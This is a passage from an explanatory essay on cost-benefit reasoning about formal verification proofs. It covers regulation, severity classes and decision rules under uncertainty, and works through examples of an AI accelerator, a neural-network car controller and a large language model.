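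The factor helps when people cannot agree on a price. If one person puts L at $30m and another at $240m, both figures are above $25m, so both would lead to the proof under the stricter rule, even though both are below the ordinary break-even loss for the checker. The company must also count benefits to workers and the public, including avoided harm, but only its own costs.

HSE does not let a company use this calculation to avoid established good practice. It also expects the company to vary its assumptions, because some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. If the cost only slightly exceeds the limit, the company has not made a convincing case for rejecting the measure.

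### What does AI law require?

Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's law on frontier AI requires a formal proof. The AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, it requires tests against metrics and probability thresholds that the company sets in advance. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules.

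California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks but lets them choose the method. A company could include a proof in its evidence under either law, but neither specifies which tests the proof would replace, whereas DO-333 does so for aircraft.

### Do severity classes avoid setting a price?

Critics can object that severity classes contain the same value judgements as prices but make them harder to see. In ISO 26262, a failure that could kill one person gets the same severity rating as one that could kill 40. Adding the ratings also makes one step in severity count as much as one step in how often the situation arises, which is a judgement about the value of an injury.

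The boundaries can also move without any change in the harm. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2020) reports that version 3.1 of the Common Criteria raised the threshold for formal methods by one level. Each boundary also implies a price. If p, s and d are the same for level C and level D components, a company that would buy the $2m checker proof for level D but not for level C values a level D loss at more than $250m and a level C loss at less.

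Defenders of a standard can reply that it at least puts the judgement in a published document before any company knows what a particular proof will cost. People also find it easier to agree that a death is worse than a broken arm than to agree on a price for either.

This reply works well for cars, where most of the harm is physical injury. It is weaker for AI, because ISO 26262 has no rating for a leaked medical record, a false belief or loneliness. A committee would first have to rank these harms, and its members would probably repeat many of the arguments about price. The committee could start with more easily established facts, such as how many people a failure could affect and whether anyone could undo the damage.

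### Choosing when only a range is known

Under deep uncertainty, people cannot agree on how likely different losses are, but they may agree on a range of possible losses. The company should buy the proof if the whole range lies above the break-even loss, and should not if the whole range lies below it. If the range includes the break-even loss, the company needs another rule.

The worst-case rule uses only the highest loss in the range. Suppose an error in the permission checker could cost between $50m and $2bn. The $2bn figure is above the $250m break-even loss, so the company buys the proof.

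The regret rule compares each choice with what would have been best in hindsight. If the company buys the proof and the loss would have been only $50m, the benefit is 0.8% of that, or $0.4m, so it has wasted $1.6m. If it declines and the loss would have been $2bn, it has given up a $16m benefit to save $2m, a regret of $14m. The company chooses the option with the smaller maximum regret, which is to buy. When the range straddles the break-even loss, this rule amounts to buying if:

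(lowest loss + highest loss) / 2 > break-even loss

The two rules can disagree. If the language model could cause a loss of between $100m and $30bn, the worst-case rule favours the $2m proof because the highest loss exceeds $20bn. The regret rule rejects the proof because the midpoint is only about $15bn, but would favour it if the top of the range were $50bn. Both rules depend heavily on the highest loss, which usually has the least evidence behind it. Neither rule favours the proof over the testing that would prevent ten times as many losses for the same money.

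A small pilot proof can provide better evidence about ΔC, s and d, although it reveals nothing about L. Suppose an error in the checker would cost $500m and the company thinks s × d is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.1. The $2m proof would bring a benefit of $4m in the first case and $0.5m in the second, for an average gain of $0.25m after its cost. If a $200,000 pilot would show which case is true, the company can stop when the answer is 0.1. Its average gain is then:

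50% × ($4m − $2m) − $0.2m = $0.8m

The pilot should include the hardest part of the component, because success on an easy part is weak evidence that the rest will succeed. A company without its own experts can hire them. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (2025) describes this arrangement for programs that control industrial equipment.

### Three components compared

The procedure gives different results for an AI accelerator's arithmetic unit, a small neural-network controller and a large language model. The inputs in this table are invented.

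| Component | ΔC | p | s × d | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic unit | $2m | 1% | 0.9 | $222m |
| Neural-network controller | $0.2m | 1% | 0.2 | $100m |
| Large language model | $2m | 1% | 0.01 | $20bn |

An AI accelerator is a chip that performs the multiplications and additions in neural networks. If the company has sold 100,000 of them and replacing each would cost $5,000, a recall would cost $500m, so proving the arithmetic unit correct is worthwhile.

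Many accelerators use 8-bit numbers, so testers can try every pair in a single multiplier. But a unit that multiplies 16 pairs and adds the products has 2^256 possible inputs, or about 10^77, so engineers should prove the combined operation correct. Adding floating-point numbers in a different order can change the rounded total, so the specification must fix the order or limit the error.

Tests should cover the whole chip running real neural networks, as well as its behaviour at different temperatures and voltages. Once the chips are in use, their owners can regularly run calculations with known answers to detect ageing and manufacturing defects, which the proof does not cover.

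The company should drop the proof if p is below about 0.4%, perhaps because the same unit has worked for years in an earlier chip. It should also drop the proof if a software update could cheaply avoid any faulty operation, or if experiments show that the likely errors hardly affect the networks' answers.

Suppose a small neural network controls the distance between a driverless car and the vehicle in front. Engineers should first check whether an ordinary program could do the job just as well. If not, they should try to prove that the car keeps a safe distance for every permitted speed, starting distance and braking force. They should also prove that a simple backup program can stop the car.

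A failure could kill someone (rated 3), the situation is common (4) and no driver can take over (3). The total of 10 puts the software at level D. The break-even loss of $100m equals ten deaths at $10m each, and ten deaths are plausible for a fault shared by thousands of cars.

The proof would prevent only 20% of the losses because many failures start with the sensors or with conditions outside the mathematical model. Tests should therefore concentrate on poor visibility, slippery roads and the car's actual computer. If the car's speed, distance or braking leaves the range that the proof covers during use, the car should record this and switch to the backup program.

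These records could reverse the choice. If 19 out of 20 dangerous situations fall outside the proved range, s × d is at most 0.05 and the break-even loss rises to at least $400m. The company might then do better to improve the sensors or extend the model before paying for another proof.

For the language model, the $20bn break-even loss corresponds to 2,000 deaths at $10m per life. If the company considers the far larger catastrophe that some people believe AI could cause, it must set p to the chance of that catastrophe rather than the 1% chance of any serious loss. If that chance is one in a million, the break-even loss rises to $200tn. The company should instead spend the $2m on more tests or, if the model has access to valuable files, on the permission checker.

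Testers should sample the model's answers to ordinary requests and also search for inputs that make it fail. Testing will miss some failures, so monitoring matters more here than for the other two components. The company can release a new version to a small group first, review a sample of conversations, accept reports from outsiders and keep the previous version ready in case it has to withdraw the new one.

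A proof about the model would become attractive if researchers found a specification that covered 20% of recorded incidents and a tool that could prove the model met it for $2m, because the break-even loss would fall to about $1bn. If incident records showed that almost all the harm came from conversations and from actions that users had permitted, the company should move money from the checker to testing and monitoring.
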